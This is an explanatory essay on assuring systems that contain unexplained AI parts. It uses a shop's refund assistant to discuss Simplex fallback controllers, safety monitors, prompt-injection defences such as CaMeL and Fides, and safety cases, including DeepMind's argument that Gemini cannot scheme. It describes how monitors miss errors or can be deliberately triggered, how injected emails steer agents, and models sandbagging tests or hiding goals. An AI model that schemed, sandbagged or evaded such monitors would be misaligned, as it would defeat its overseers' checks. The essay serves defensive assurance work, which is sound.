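Hostile users also break the sampling assumption, because they choose their messages. Suppose one particular wording always produces a full refund, and an ordinary customer would use it once in 10 million messages. A trial with 2,995 ordinary requests would almost certainly not include it. But an attacker who finds it can send it repeatedly and share it with others. The failure rate on those messages is 100 percent, whatever the trial showed. Levy and Katz explicitly exclude this case, since their method assumes that changes to the input are random and not malicious.

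The shop can hire people to attack the assistant and count how often they succeed, but the result applies only to attacks like theirs. Attackers who learn which methods fail will try others. The $100 estimate doesn't cover those new attacks, which could cost the shop up to $100,000 a day, the most that the limits in its code allow.

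## Designs that limit what an unexplained part can do

The $100,000 maximum holds even for messages that nobody has tested, because the shop's code enforces it whatever the language model writes. The maximum is an influence bound, a stated limit on how much harm one component can cause, or how often it can fail, together with the assumptions it depends on. Engineers built systems around such limits long before language models, mostly for machines that can collide with things.

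### A simple controller behind a complex one

The best-known design is the Simplex architecture. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates it to about 20 years earlier. An advanced controller, which may be a learned model, normally runs the machine. A baseline controller does less, but is simple enough for engineers to verify. A decision module monitors the machine and switches control to the baseline controller when danger is near. *S3A* (2012) describes the idea as using simplicity to control complexity, and lists pacemakers and aircraft electronics among its uses.

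The decision module only has to detect which states are recoverable, and it needs no information about why the advanced controller acts as it does. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines recoverable states as safe states from which the baseline controller can keep the machine safe from then on.

Kobayashi, Bondu and Ishikawa (2024), in *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement*, derived the handover rule for a car that has to stop at a chosen spot on the shoulder. A car with speed v that brakes at a comfortable rate b needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop, so its state is recoverable as long as

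distance left ≥ v² / (2b)

The decision module acts only once per cycle, so handing over at exactly that distance would be too late. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore assume that the AI accelerates as hard as the car can during the current cycle and, if the AI keeps control, during the next one.

Suppose a car is traveling at 10 meters per second, can brake or accelerate at 2 meters per second squared, and has a cycle of one second. It needs 25 meters to stop. After two seconds of full acceleration, it would have covered 24 meters and reached 14 meters per second, and would need another 49 meters to stop. The decision module therefore has to hand over once fewer than 73 meters remain. The extra 48 meters are a margin for not knowing what the AI will do. The rule assumes only that the AI stays within the car's physical abilities and the speed limit.

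The guarantee depends on three conditions, which also apply to the refund assistant.

| Condition | Car | Refund assistant |
|---|---|---|
| The model of danger is correct | The car can really brake at that rate, which ice would prevent | The rules in the code recognize a harmful refund |
| The switch happens in time | The module looks two cycles ahead | The code checks each refund before the money leaves |
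| The fallback is safe | Stopping on the shoulder is safe | Holding the request for a person does little harm |

Timing is easier for the shop than for the car, because no money moves until the code approves the payment, but danger is harder to model. Speed and distance show that a car is about to overshoot, whereas the code can't distinguish a $64 refund for a broken kettle from a $64 refund for an intact one.

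The fallback can be much less capable than the part it replaces. The fallback in Auto GCAS, an aircraft system that prevents collisions with the ground, is a fixed roll-and-pull maneuver, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021). *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) applies the same principle to newer AI controllers and requires only that the fallback can maintain or restore safety.

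Engineers may not need to verify the fallback in advance. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) replaced advance verification with checks while the system runs, and proved that the architecture is still safe. In one case study, groups of F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks provably avoided collisions, even though the networks occasionally issued unsafe commands.

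### What developers must show about a monitor

The decision module is one kind of safety monitor. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote a set of template safety arguments for the UK defense laboratory Dstl, including one for monitors. A developer who uses the monitor template has to show that a safe and useful region of operation can be defined in terms easier to verify than the AI itself. The developer also has to show that the monitor can detect when the system leaves this region, and that a recovery action can then bring it back.

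The template describes three kinds of guard. An environment guard checks for conditions in which the AI performs poorly, such as bad weather. The shop might use one to hold messages in languages it never tested. A health guard checks for signs that the AI is performing poorly, for example by changing an input slightly to see whether the answer changes. The shop could reword a message several times and hold the refund if the decisions differ. A behavior guard compares inputs and outputs with fixed bounds, such as the $200 limit.

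Each kind misses some errors. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that a small change in input can greatly change an AI's output without taking it outside the permitted bounds. If the assistant pays for a kettle that "arrived cracked" but refuses when it "was cracked on arrival", both decisions are within the $200 limit. Rewording would expose that inconsistency, but not a mistake the model makes with every wording.

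Bloomfield and colleagues also list reasons to doubt a monitor. It may respond too slowly, or depend on the same data as the part it checks. A monitor that intervenes too readily can itself make the wider system unsafe, and an attacker might trigger it deliberately to force the system into its reduced mode.

A monitor also needs stronger evidence behind it than the part it watches. Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023), in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, explain that aircraft engineers might develop a monitor to level A, the strictest level of assurance, so that the complex function needs only level C. They find compelling evidence that such monitoring works well in aviation, but see difficulties when the complex function is a learned model. The monitor would have to detect all the model's failures under all operating conditions, and they are unsure this is feasible. Many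 monitors that detect unfamiliar inputs are themselves learned models. If the decision logic has to weigh uncertain evidence, verifying it may be at least as hard as verifying the AI.

By this standard, the shop's filter is a weak basis for a limit because the filter is also unexplained. The $200 check is much better because an engineer can read the whole rule in a minute.

### Replacing a part with its worst possible version

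To find out where a learned part needs a guard, engineers can imagine the worst version of it. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe a method that Dreossi and colleagues developed for systems containing a learned classifier:

1. In a simulation, replace the learned part with a simple stand-in.
2. Make the stand-in always right, and search for situations in which the whole system fails.
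3. Make it perform as badly as possible, and search again.
4. Study the real part only in situations where the system is safe with the perfect version and fails with the bad one.

If the system is safe in a given situation even with the worst version of the part, the part cannot cause a failure there, and nobody needs to understand it to rule that out. If the system fails even with a perfect version, something else is causing the failure. Dreossi and colleagues used this method to find failures involving a self-driving vehicle's perception system.

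The shop could apply it to the rule that no customer should receive more than the shop owes them.

| Situation | Perfect language model | Worst language model | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| The day's 501st refund request | Code blocks payment | Code blocks payment | The code that counts refunds |
| The lookup tool reports $150 for a $64 kettle | Overpays | Overpays | The lookup tool |
| A customer falsely claims that a kettle arrived broken, and a photo shows it intact | Refuses | Pays up to $200 | The language model |

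Testing the system with the model switched off does not show how the system would handle a bad model, which may request 500 refunds.

The results depend on which rule the engineers choose. The model matters in the third row, but the rule that the shop must never pay out more than $100,000 a day holds even with the worst model. When engineers use a search to sort the situations, a "safe" result may mean only that the search found no failure. For refund totals, the shop can do the arithmetic instead of searching.

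### A ceiling in the payment service

In the worst case, the language model would request $200 for all 500 refunds every day and reach the $100,000 daily maximum. If the payment service also rejected any refund that would take the day's total above $5,000, the worst case would fall to $5,000 a day whatever the model did, and 25 refunds of $200 would reach that limit.

The $100 estimate from testing was an average for ordinary requests to an unchanged model, while the $5,000 ceiling also covers hostile customers and unannounced updates. The ceiling applies per day, not per incident, so a fault that goes unnoticed for ten days could cost $50,000. An attacker who starts just before midnight could take $10,000 within minutes.

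The shop could record the ceiling like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Component | Hosted language model and its fine-tune |
| Harm limited | Money paid out as refunds |
| Limit | $5,000 a day |
| Enforced by | The payment service |
| Assumptions | The assistant has no other way to move money; its credentials cannot raise the ceiling; the service counts simultaneous requests correctly |
| Not covered | Refunds wrongly refused, disclosure of data, harmful advice |

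The assumption about simultaneous requests is easy to overlook. If the day's total is $4,900 and two $100 refunds arrive together, a badly written program may check both against the old total and pay both, even if together they exceed the limit. The service has to reserve the amount for one before it checks the other. The assumption about other ways to move money holds only if the inventory is complete. If somebody gives the assistant a tool for issuing gift cards without listing it, the recorded limit is wrong.

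The last row matters just as much, because the search could return another customer's emails by mistake and the model could copy them into its reply. Even a payment ceiling of zero would not prevent that. To prevent it, the shop could have its code search only emails that belong to the account number the code attached to the message. The model would then never receive another customer's emails, so it could not reveal them.

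Harmful advice is harder to limit. A customer might ask whether the cracked kettle is safe to use in the meantime, and a wrong answer could lead to an electric shock. A check on amounts would not catch this. The shop could make the model choose from 20 replies its staff wrote, so that the worst outcome is the wrong reply from that list. But then the assistant could answer only the questions the staff had anticipated.

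### Controlling which data can trigger an action

A language model reads instructions and data as one stream of text, so an email can influence which tool the model calls next. Some newer designs record where each piece of data came from and check that record before every tool call.

CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) divides the work between two language models. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A privileged model reads only the user's request, which CaMeL treats as trusted, and writes a plan as a short program. A quarantined model reads emails and other untrusted text, but it has no tools and can only return values, such as a name or an address, for the plan to use. Ordinary code runs the plan, labels each value with its source and permitted readers, and checks these labels against the developer's rules before each tool call.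 Text in an email can therefore change a value, but it can't add a step to the plan.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Fides, a related system built at Microsoft. Fides labels data by whether it is trusted and who may read it, and combines these labels by fixed rules. Data that comes partly from an untrusted source is labeled untrusted. If Ann, Bob and Cho may read one document, and Bob, Cho and Dee may read another, only Bob and Cho may read a summary of both.

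Nobody can tell exactly which parts of its input influenced a language model's output. Fides therefore gives the output the combined label of everything the model read. Two main rules then apply:

- The model may take a consequential action, such as a payment, only if it has read nothing untrusted.
- Data may go only to people who are allowed to read it.

After reading a single untrusted email, the model could no longer make payments, so Fides stores untrusted text under a name such as "email 1" and shows the planning model only the name. The planning model can pass the text to a tool without seeing it, or have an isolated model answer a question about it. The developer can restrict that answer to yes or no, so the email adds at most one bit of information to the plan.

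Costa and colleagues prove that the label checks can enforce a property called explicit secrecy, meaning that confidential data does not flow directly to places outsiders can see. The property does not cover what outsiders can infer from the agent's choices. If an agent contacts a courier only when a customer's file mentions a disability, the courier learns something even from a blank message. The proof also does not show that the content is correct, since an email could still make the isolated model write a false summary.

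The shop would have to adapt either design, because both treat the user's request as trusted, and here the users are customers. It could label their messages untrusted and write the plan itself:

1. Look up the order for the account number that the code attached.
2. Ask the isolated model whether the message reports damage, allowing only yes or no.
3. If yes, refund the price in the order record to the card that the customer used.

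A dishonest customer can still get a false "yes", and that one bit is enough to decide the refund. But the amount and the card no longer depend on anything the customer wrote. If the code also allows only one refund per order, customers can gain at most the price of what they bought.

### How many tasks the agent can still do

Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo, a set of 97 everyday tasks for agents. When Fides enforced its rules, none of the benchmark's attacks broke them. The table shows the percentage of tasks that GPT-4o agents completed when not under attack.

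| Kind of task | Simple agent, no rules | Simple agent with rules | Fides with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack messages | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |
| **Average** | 84.3 | 41.9 | 50.0 |

Protection reduced the number of tasks the agent completed, although Fides recovered some of the loss. Switching to a better model, OpenAI's o1, also raised the share of travel tasks Fides completed from 41 to 68 percent. But some of the failures were intentional, because many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the rules forbid.

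In another banking task, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent judged a payment suspicious by its amount alone, without reading the untrusted description, and changed the password. This broke no rule, because the rules control what data can influence a decision, not whether the decision is sensible.

Papers differ on how much CaMeL reduces task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that performance stayed comparable. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, cite both CaMeL and Fides for a loss of up to 30 percent in AgentDojo. They also argue that such comparisons are unfair because companies rarely let unprotected agents act alone. In practice, a person approves each consequential action, so a fairer measure is how many tasks an agent completes without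 asking anyone.

The protected designs let the agent complete more tasks without asking for approval. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an agent that needed approval for every consequential action completed 24.3 percent of tasks alone. Adding labels and rules raised this to 35.5 percent, because the agent had to ask only when an action broke a rule. Fides reached 50.1 percent, and Prudentia, a new version by Kolluri and colleagues, reached 59.1 percent.

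Prudentia gives the planning model the rules in advance, so the model can look for a plan that satisfies them. Prudentia can also ask a person to vouch for a document. If an email lists ten jobs, the person approves the email once instead of ten separate actions. This saves time, but the person has to notice anything harmful in the email. Kolluri and colleagues warn that people who see too many requests start approving them without thinking.

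They also state that their guarantee does not prevent a model from inventing facts or misunderstanding its task, and that it holds only if the tools and their descriptions are trustworthy. The shop can't simply assume that its order-lookup tool is trustworthy, since the tool may contain a second language model.

Other successors extend the checks. CaMeLoT examines the whole plan before any tool runs. It turns the plan into a diagram of every path the program could take, and a standard verification program checks rules such as

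AG(send_money ⇒ not (recipient_tainted or amount_tainted))

AG means "at every step on every path", and "tainted" means the value depends on untrusted data. The shop could also require that every refusal eventually leads to a reply, a rule that CaMeL's separate checks on each tool call cannot naturally express. If a plan fails, the privileged model receives the path that caused the failure and tries again. CaMeLoT allows for a loop repeating any number of times, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) applies CaMeL to groups of agents, and *Flowsh* (2026) adds label checks to the command shell, where an agent can run almost any program.

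### The code that enforces the limit

All these limits depend on ordinary code, and the earlier evidence on code review suggests that perhaps nobody has read it. The refund assistant's daily ceiling, for example, depends on when a day begins, and an AI tool wrote the shop's date-handling code. If that code resets the total at midnight in two time zones, the real ceiling is $10,000.

Simplex has the same weakness. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that Simplex's guarantee holds only if the decision module and safety controller run correctly in every cycle. An operating system fault that crashes either one removes the protection. *S3A* describes a version that runs both on a separate chip.

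Placing the ceiling in the payment service similarly separates it from the shop's own code. The shop then depends on code it cannot read, but it can test the limit directly. In a test account, it could set a $10 ceiling and try to exceed it with a payment one cent over the limit, with simultaneous requests, and with requests around midnight. It should also check that the service stops paying when it cannot read the day's total, rather than treating the total as zero.

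A formal proof can cover every case within stated bounds, while tests cover only the cases somebody tries. Until recently, such proofs took experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). No person could read that much, but a program checks each logical step, so nobody has to understand or trust the model that wrote the proofs.

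According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 points where test programs call the libraries. They establish that the programs finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, for inputs under 64 megabytes and in a mathematical model of one kind of processor and operating system. This is narrower than proving that the code is correct.

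A payment program could run forever without crashing and still fail to enforce the refund ceiling, for example because it never adds refunds to the day's total. To guarantee the ceiling, the shop would need a proof that no sequence of requests can make approved refunds exceed $5,000 in one day. The program is small, so such a proof now looks practical for anyone who has the code. A person would still have to state the property correctly, including what counts as a day, and the proof would not cover a gift-card tool that bypasses the program.

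### What tighter limits cost

Suppose 500 customers a day are each owed $64, and a person needs two minutes to handle each refund the assistant cannot pay.

| Daily ceiling | Refunds the assistant pays | Staff time for the rest |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 (existing limits) | 500 | None |
| $32,000 | 500 | None |
| $20,000 | 312 | 6 hours |
| $5,000 | 78 | 14 hours |
| $1,000 | 15 | 16 hours |

The first reduction costs nothing on such a day, because the shop never needed the higher limit. Lowering the ceiling from $32,000 to $5,000 avoids up to $27,000 of loss on the worst day but adds 14 hours of work every day. At $30 an hour, that work costs $420 a day, so the lower ceiling saves money only if the worst day comes more often than about once every 64 days. A shop that could not survive losing $32,000 might choose the lower ceiling anyway.

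A low ceiling also gives attackers another way to cause harm. They could use up the $5,000 with 25 false refunds early in the morning, leaving every honest customer to wait for a person to handle their refund.

The shop could instead have the payment service pause after every $5,000 in refunds until a person has checked ten of the latest ones. On a $32,000 day, this would mean six pauses, taking about two hours in total. Checking ten refunds would expose a model that had started paying everyone $200, but if only one refund in ten were wrong, it would miss the problem about a third of the time.

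## How safety cases argue around unexplained parts

The shop now has a parts list, test results and a refund ceiling, but it still needs a safety case, which explains why these together justify switching the assistant on. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, 2026) traces safety cases to industries like aerospace, nuclear power and car making. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) suggests that AI developers use them to explain decisions to develop or deploy a system. A safety case can include a part that nobody understands, as long as it explains why the system is safe enough anyway.

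### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

A claim is a statement that is true or false, such as "the assistant never pays more than $200 in one refund". Evidence is a record that bears on the claim, such as the results of 50 attempted refunds above $200 in a test account. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. In this example, the code compares every amount with $200 before any money moves, so a test of that comparison applies to any amount the language model outputs. Without this argument, the results show only that those 50 attempts failed.

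A defeater is a specific reason for doubt. For example, a bank statement with a $240 refund would prove the claim false. If the test account runs an older version of the code, the results may be accurate but weak evidence about the live system. If the tester misread the log, the evidence is wrong.

The organization can answer a defeater, meaning a reason to doubt the safety case, by changing the system, collecting better evidence or narrowing the claim. Some doubts will remain. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) says that for a safety-critical system, someone must have assessed, communicated and accepted the risk of each remaining doubt.

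### Software of unknown provenance

Medical device makers have long had rules for using software whose development they cannot vouch for. IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software, calls it "software of unknown provenance", or SOUP. The term covers generally available software not written for medical devices, such as a commercial operating system used in an infusion pump, and older software without adequate development records.

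The standard sorts software into three classes by the harm it could contribute to: no injury, non-serious injury, and serious injury or death. The duties increase with the class. For SOUP in the most dangerous class, the manufacturer has to:

1. Identify the software by its name, maker and exact version.
2. State what the device needs it to do, and what hardware and software it needs in order to run.
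3. Check the supplier's published list of faults for any that could create a hazard.
4. Decide which parts of the software it must keep separate to control risk, and show that the separation works.
5. Plan how to evaluate and install updates.

A manufacturer can do all of this without knowing how the software works inside.

The shop could treat its hosted language model the same way, but some steps would be much harder. It can record "release 4.1" but cannot verify it. It can easily require tool calls in a fixed format, but "approve only justified refunds" is hard to state precisely enough to test. Its list of known faults would be short, because even the vendor may not know that the model tends to accept certain excuses. Separation works best, because the payment service can enforce a limit whatever the model does. The fifth step depends on the manufacturer deciding when to update, but the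 vendor can replace the shop's model overnight.

### Models that banks buy from vendors

Bank supervisors treat mathematical models similarly, including those that estimate whether a borrower will repay. In 2011 guidance known as SR 11-7, US regulators told banks to keep an inventory of models in use, under development or recently retired, and to manage vendors' models by the same principles as their own. If a vendor would not reveal its code, the bank might have to rely more on changing the inputs and seeing how the results changed, and on comparisons with other models. The bank also needed a plan in case the vendor withdrew the product.

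The UK Prudential Regulation Authority's principles, SS1/23, have applied since May 2024 to banks that use internal models to calculate their capital requirements. These banks keep inventories that cover each model's purpose, assumptions, limitations and validation findings. They also sort models into tiers by importance and complexity, and models in higher tiers get closer scrutiny. A model that is hard to explain can be rated as more complex, which can lead to closer scrutiny. Under the G7 agencies' list of AI components, poor understanding has no such consequence.

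These rules don't cover a refund assistant in an online shop, but the shop could copy the tiers. It might review the language model monthly and the order-lookup tool quarterly, then review the tool monthly too if the company admits that the tool contains a model.

### What changes when a part has learned from data

Rules for software of unknown provenance (SOUP) assume that somebody wrote the software to do a particular job, even if the records are missing. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021), written by contributors from aircraft, railway and car companies and research institutes, examines the obstacles to certifying learned components. It identifies two basic differences from ordinary software. The learning algorithms involve chance, and data, rather than instructions, mainly determines how the components behave.

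They also describe three kinds of error that come from learning itself. The shop's filter could have all of them:

- **Approximation error:** The type of model may be too simple to separate suspicious messages from innocent ones, whatever values its weights take.
- **Estimation error:** The shop's old mail is only a sample of what customers might write, so the best filter for that sample may not be the best one for future messages.
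- **Optimization error:** The training procedure may stop at a set of weights that is not the best available, even for the old mail.

None of these requires a faulty line of code, so a conventional search for bugs could miss all three.

Delseny and colleagues group the obstacles to certification into seven challenges: probabilistic assessment, resilience, specifiability, data quality and representativeness, explainability, robustness, and verifiability. Explainability is only one of these. The shop could understand its filter perfectly, for example, and still have trained it on the wrong messages. The analysis is limited to supervised learning, in which a model learns from labeled examples, and to models that finish learning before they enter service. It therefore covers the filter but not a language model that also learned through reinforcement learning.

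AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method that researchers at the University of York published in 2021, shows how to build a safety case for a learned component. It has six stages, each with a template for the matching part of the argument. For the filter, the shop would:

1. Define the filter's role and the harm it has to help prevent.
2. Turn that into measurable requirements, such as catching 95 percent of messages with planted instructions.
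3. Show that the training and test messages suit those requirements.
4. Justify the choice of model and how the shop trained it.
5. Test the filter on messages that its developers did not use.
6. Show that it works inside the whole assistant, and monitor whether the earlier assumptions still hold.

When nobody can explain a component, the first stage matters most because it determines how much the system will depend on that component. A filter that only sends messages to a human needs less evidence than one that decides on its own whether to pay. The shop has no access to the material it would need for the third and fourth stages of the vendor's model, so it has to use something closer to the SOUP approach.

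*Ergo, SMIRK is safe*, a 2023 paper by Markus Borg and colleagues, applied AMLAS to an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians with a neural network. The system ran only in a simulator, so the paper shows that a team can complete all six AMLAS stages but provides no evidence about the system's safety on real roads.

Standards bodies have begun to adapt their rules. For road vehicles, ISO published the specification ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024. It builds on existing standards for faulty electronics and for hazards that arise without a fault, and includes guidance on safety arguments for AI. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, opened a consultation in November 2025 on its first regulatory proposal for trustworthy AI. The usual aviation software standard, DO-178C, relies on tracing each requirement to the code that implements it. Engineers cannot do that with a neural network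 because no particular weight implements "recognize a runway".

### Kinds of claim and one trial

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 112 studies and sorts their claims, arguments and evidence. The examples below adapt its types of claims to the refund assistant.

| Kind of claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Absolute | The assistant is acceptably safe for handling refunds |
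| Marginal | It makes no more wrong refunds than the staff did |
| Constrained | It is safe for messages in English about orders under $200 |
| Envelope-constrained | It is safe within tested conditions, and hands over to a person outside them |
| Capability-limited by controls | Its credentials cannot pay a card the customer did not use |
| Capability-limited by the model itself | The model refuses dishonest requests |

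The last two rows differ most in how much an engineer has to know about the model. An engineer can check credentials without studying the model, but a claim about what the model refuses depends on how it behaves with messages nobody has tried. Lee and colleagues count refusals that come from an outside filter as a control, but the shop's filter is itself a learned part that nobody can explain, so the safety case would still rely on an unexplained part.

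Arguments also vary in how much understanding they require. Four kinds can work with a part that nobody understands. A demonstrative argument shows that several safeguards together meet the requirements, and a capability-oriented one shows that the system can't do the harmful thing. A comparative argument shows that the system is no worse than an alternative, and a risk-based one estimates the risk and compares it with a limit. A causal argument depends on knowledge of the mechanism, because it explains why a failure happened and why a repair will prevent it. A normative argument relies on compliance with a recognized standard, so it is only as good as that standard.

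Evidence falls into seven categories: tests and user studies, benchmark comparisons, risk models, expert judgment, formal proofs, operating records, and studies of a model's inner workings. Lee and colleagues let these categories overlap because a real safety case usually combines several.

They found three common weaknesses in the studies. Authors often claimed that a system was "no worse" than another without saying whether anyone had shown that the other was safe. They often didn't say how independent, recent or reproducible their evidence was. At most about 10 percent of the studies connected claims to monitoring after deployment, which matters most if a supplier can change a part without notice.

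Lee and colleagues tried their method on a government system for evaluating bids from suppliers. Two people normally score each bid, and the new system replaced one of them with GPT-4o. The model received the bid and the scoring rules, but no past decisions, because training it to copy those could have inflated its agreement with human reviewers. Lee and colleagues had no list of correct scores, so in the safety case they claimed only that a person and the model together were at least as safe, fair and reliable as two people.

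On 200 synthetic bids, the inconsistency rate was 2.8 percent for the mixed pairs and 3.0 percent for the human pairs. This evidence is too weak to support Lee and colleagues' conclusion that the government could safely adopt the system. A difference of 0.2 percentage points on 200 bids is less than half a bid. Their second test compared the 2.8 percent with a limit of 5 percent, which a mixed pair could meet even if it were clearly less consistent than two people. Above all, they measured consistency rather than correctness, and a person and a model that both favored the longest bid would agree almost every time.

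### An argument that a model cannot scheme

In 2025, Google DeepMind published one of the most explicit safety cases for a frontier model. In it, Mary Phuong and colleagues argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Proving that the model had no such goals would have been much harder, so they argued that it lacked the ability to act on any.

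The argument has two premises. To cause severe harm this way, a model needs both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, which is knowledge of its own circumstances, such as whether developers are testing it. And Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these. In symbols, with H for severe harm, S for stealth and A for awareness:

H ⇒ (S and A)

not S, or not A

therefore not H

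The conclusion follows if both premises are true. The first rests on published research and DeepMind's own threat analysis, and the second on tests with tasks that stand in for the real abilities. The argument doesn't require an explanation of how Gemini works, but it does require showing that the tests would have revealed the abilities if Gemini had them.

Barrett and colleagues, a team of six, spent about four person-months reviewing the published case. DeepMind clarified the main claim beforehand and could comment on a draft, but otherwise had little contact with the team. The reviewers praised the case for its clear structure and its openness about possible defeaters, but challenged both of its premises.

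They countered the first by pointing to harm that needed no stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In August 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders into the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, the ordinary checks failed to stop a single change from reaching a powerful system.

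The CrowdStrike example is stronger than the Knight example. Barrett and colleagues defined severe harm as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties, and the Knight loss falls below that. Both events were accidents, so they don't show how easily somebody could cause such harm on purpose. But a model trying to cause it would need to get only one damaging change past the same checks. DeepMind could reply that it meant worse harm, such as significant damage to humanity. The published case does not define "severe harm", so a reader cannot tell whether the CrowdStrike example refutes it.

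*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) identifies the same gap in a scheming argument that is one branch of a larger example. Safety engineers usually list the ways harm could happen, then argue about each. The branch instead rested on the assumption that every path to scheming-related harm needed stealth and awareness. The larger example fixed this by going through the paths and adding controls.

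To assess the second premise, Barrett and colleagues asked how much more likely the test results would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose, for example, that safe models pass a test 95 percent of the time, and that before the test you think a model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. A pass raises your confidence that the model is safe to 95 percent if dangerous models pass only 5 percent of the time, but only to 51 percent if they detect the test and pass 90 percent of the time.

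Barrett and colleagues gave no such figures for Gemini because these would have depended too much on their own judgment. They concluded that the tests moderately supported the narrow claim that Gemini did not reliably show these abilities on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked them in real use. DeepMind also had no proof that the model was not sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). Barrett and colleagues think behavioral tests alone cannot justify such a high-stakes decision.

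They also complained that they could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment, which teams would use the model, or how long the conclusion was supposed to last. The last question is especially important because developers deliberately improve some of the abilities the model is supposed to lack. An assistant that understands its own situation is more useful, so commercial progress could make the safety case obsolete.

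The review is also biased, because the reviewers set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, and one of them, Robin Bloomfield, helped create Assurance 2.0, the method they used to judge the case. Their objections to the case's format depend on accepting that method, but the CrowdStrike example does not.

### A safety argument for the refund assistant

Following this advice, the shop starts with the decision the argument has to support, about whether the assistant may pay refunds without human approval from January to March. The argument's main claim is that the assistant will pay out no more than $5,000 on any day, and that wrong refunds to ordinary customers will average no more than $400 a day.

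| Branch | Claim | Evidence | Strongest defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | The assistant can move money only through the payment service | Parts list, a search of the code, and a month of logged tool calls | Somebody could add another tool, such as one for gift cards, without updating the list |
| Testing | At most 0.4 percent of refunds to ordinary customers are wrong | 2,995 checked refunds with no errors found, plus allowances for checking mistakes and unfamiliar requests | The vendor may have replaced the model since the trial |
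| Enforced limits | The payment service stops at $5,000 a day | Failed attempts to exceed a ceiling in a test account | The payment company's live service may work differently from the test account |

The shop can largely answer the first defeater with code that rejects any tool call not on an approved list. If somebody added a gift-card tool, the assistant could not use it until a second person approved the change. The claim would then depend on a rule an engineer can read, rather than on staff remembering to update a document.

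The second doubt is harder to reduce, because the shop can detect a new model with daily checks but cannot stop the vendor from introducing one. The shop should record this as a remaining doubt, along with the potential loss of up to $5,000 a day until somebody notices the change. It could reduce the third doubt by briefly setting the live refund ceiling to $10 and trying to refund $11 to its own card.

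The ceiling protects the shop even if the test results are worthless, but an unlisted way to pay would bypass it. The shop should therefore deal with the inventory defeater first.

The argument includes no explanation of why the language model approves or refuses a refund, because this claim doesn't require one. Showing that the assistant treats customers fairly, or that it never gives dangerous advice about a cracked kettle, would require different evidence.

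### Confirmation bias and paperwork

The people who write a safety case usually want the system to be approved. They may look for evidence that supports approval and stop when the document looks complete. Barrett and colleagues cite this bias and developers' conflicting incentives as reasons for outside review.

In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had recently been completed, but in an official review published in 2009, the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the case had missed the key dangers. Many of those involved had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and treated the safety case as paperwork.

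Supporters of safety cases reply that listing defeaters makes doubts explicit, so readers can see what remains unresolved. This helps only if somebody has to act on those doubts. About 40 percent of the hazards in the Nimrod safety case were still marked "open" when its authors presented the work as finished. DeepMind listed defeaters to its own argument, but according to Barrett and colleagues, it neither estimated the remaining risks nor explained why they were acceptable.

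OpenAI has tried to give doubts about a safety case more weight. In its September 2026 guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure. Another staff member looks for holes in the argument, assesses the risk independently and writes a dissent report. The training team must respond before senior leaders review the case, and any one of those leaders can veto the run. If a newly found problem could invalidate the case, the company starts a plan to pause all affected runs.

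OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out safeguards that such a case could draw on, including model alignment, sandboxing and monitoring.

The dissent report addresses confirmation bias more directly than a list of defeaters from the original authors would. But its writer and the senior reviewers all work for the company that wants to train the model, so outside review is still valuable.

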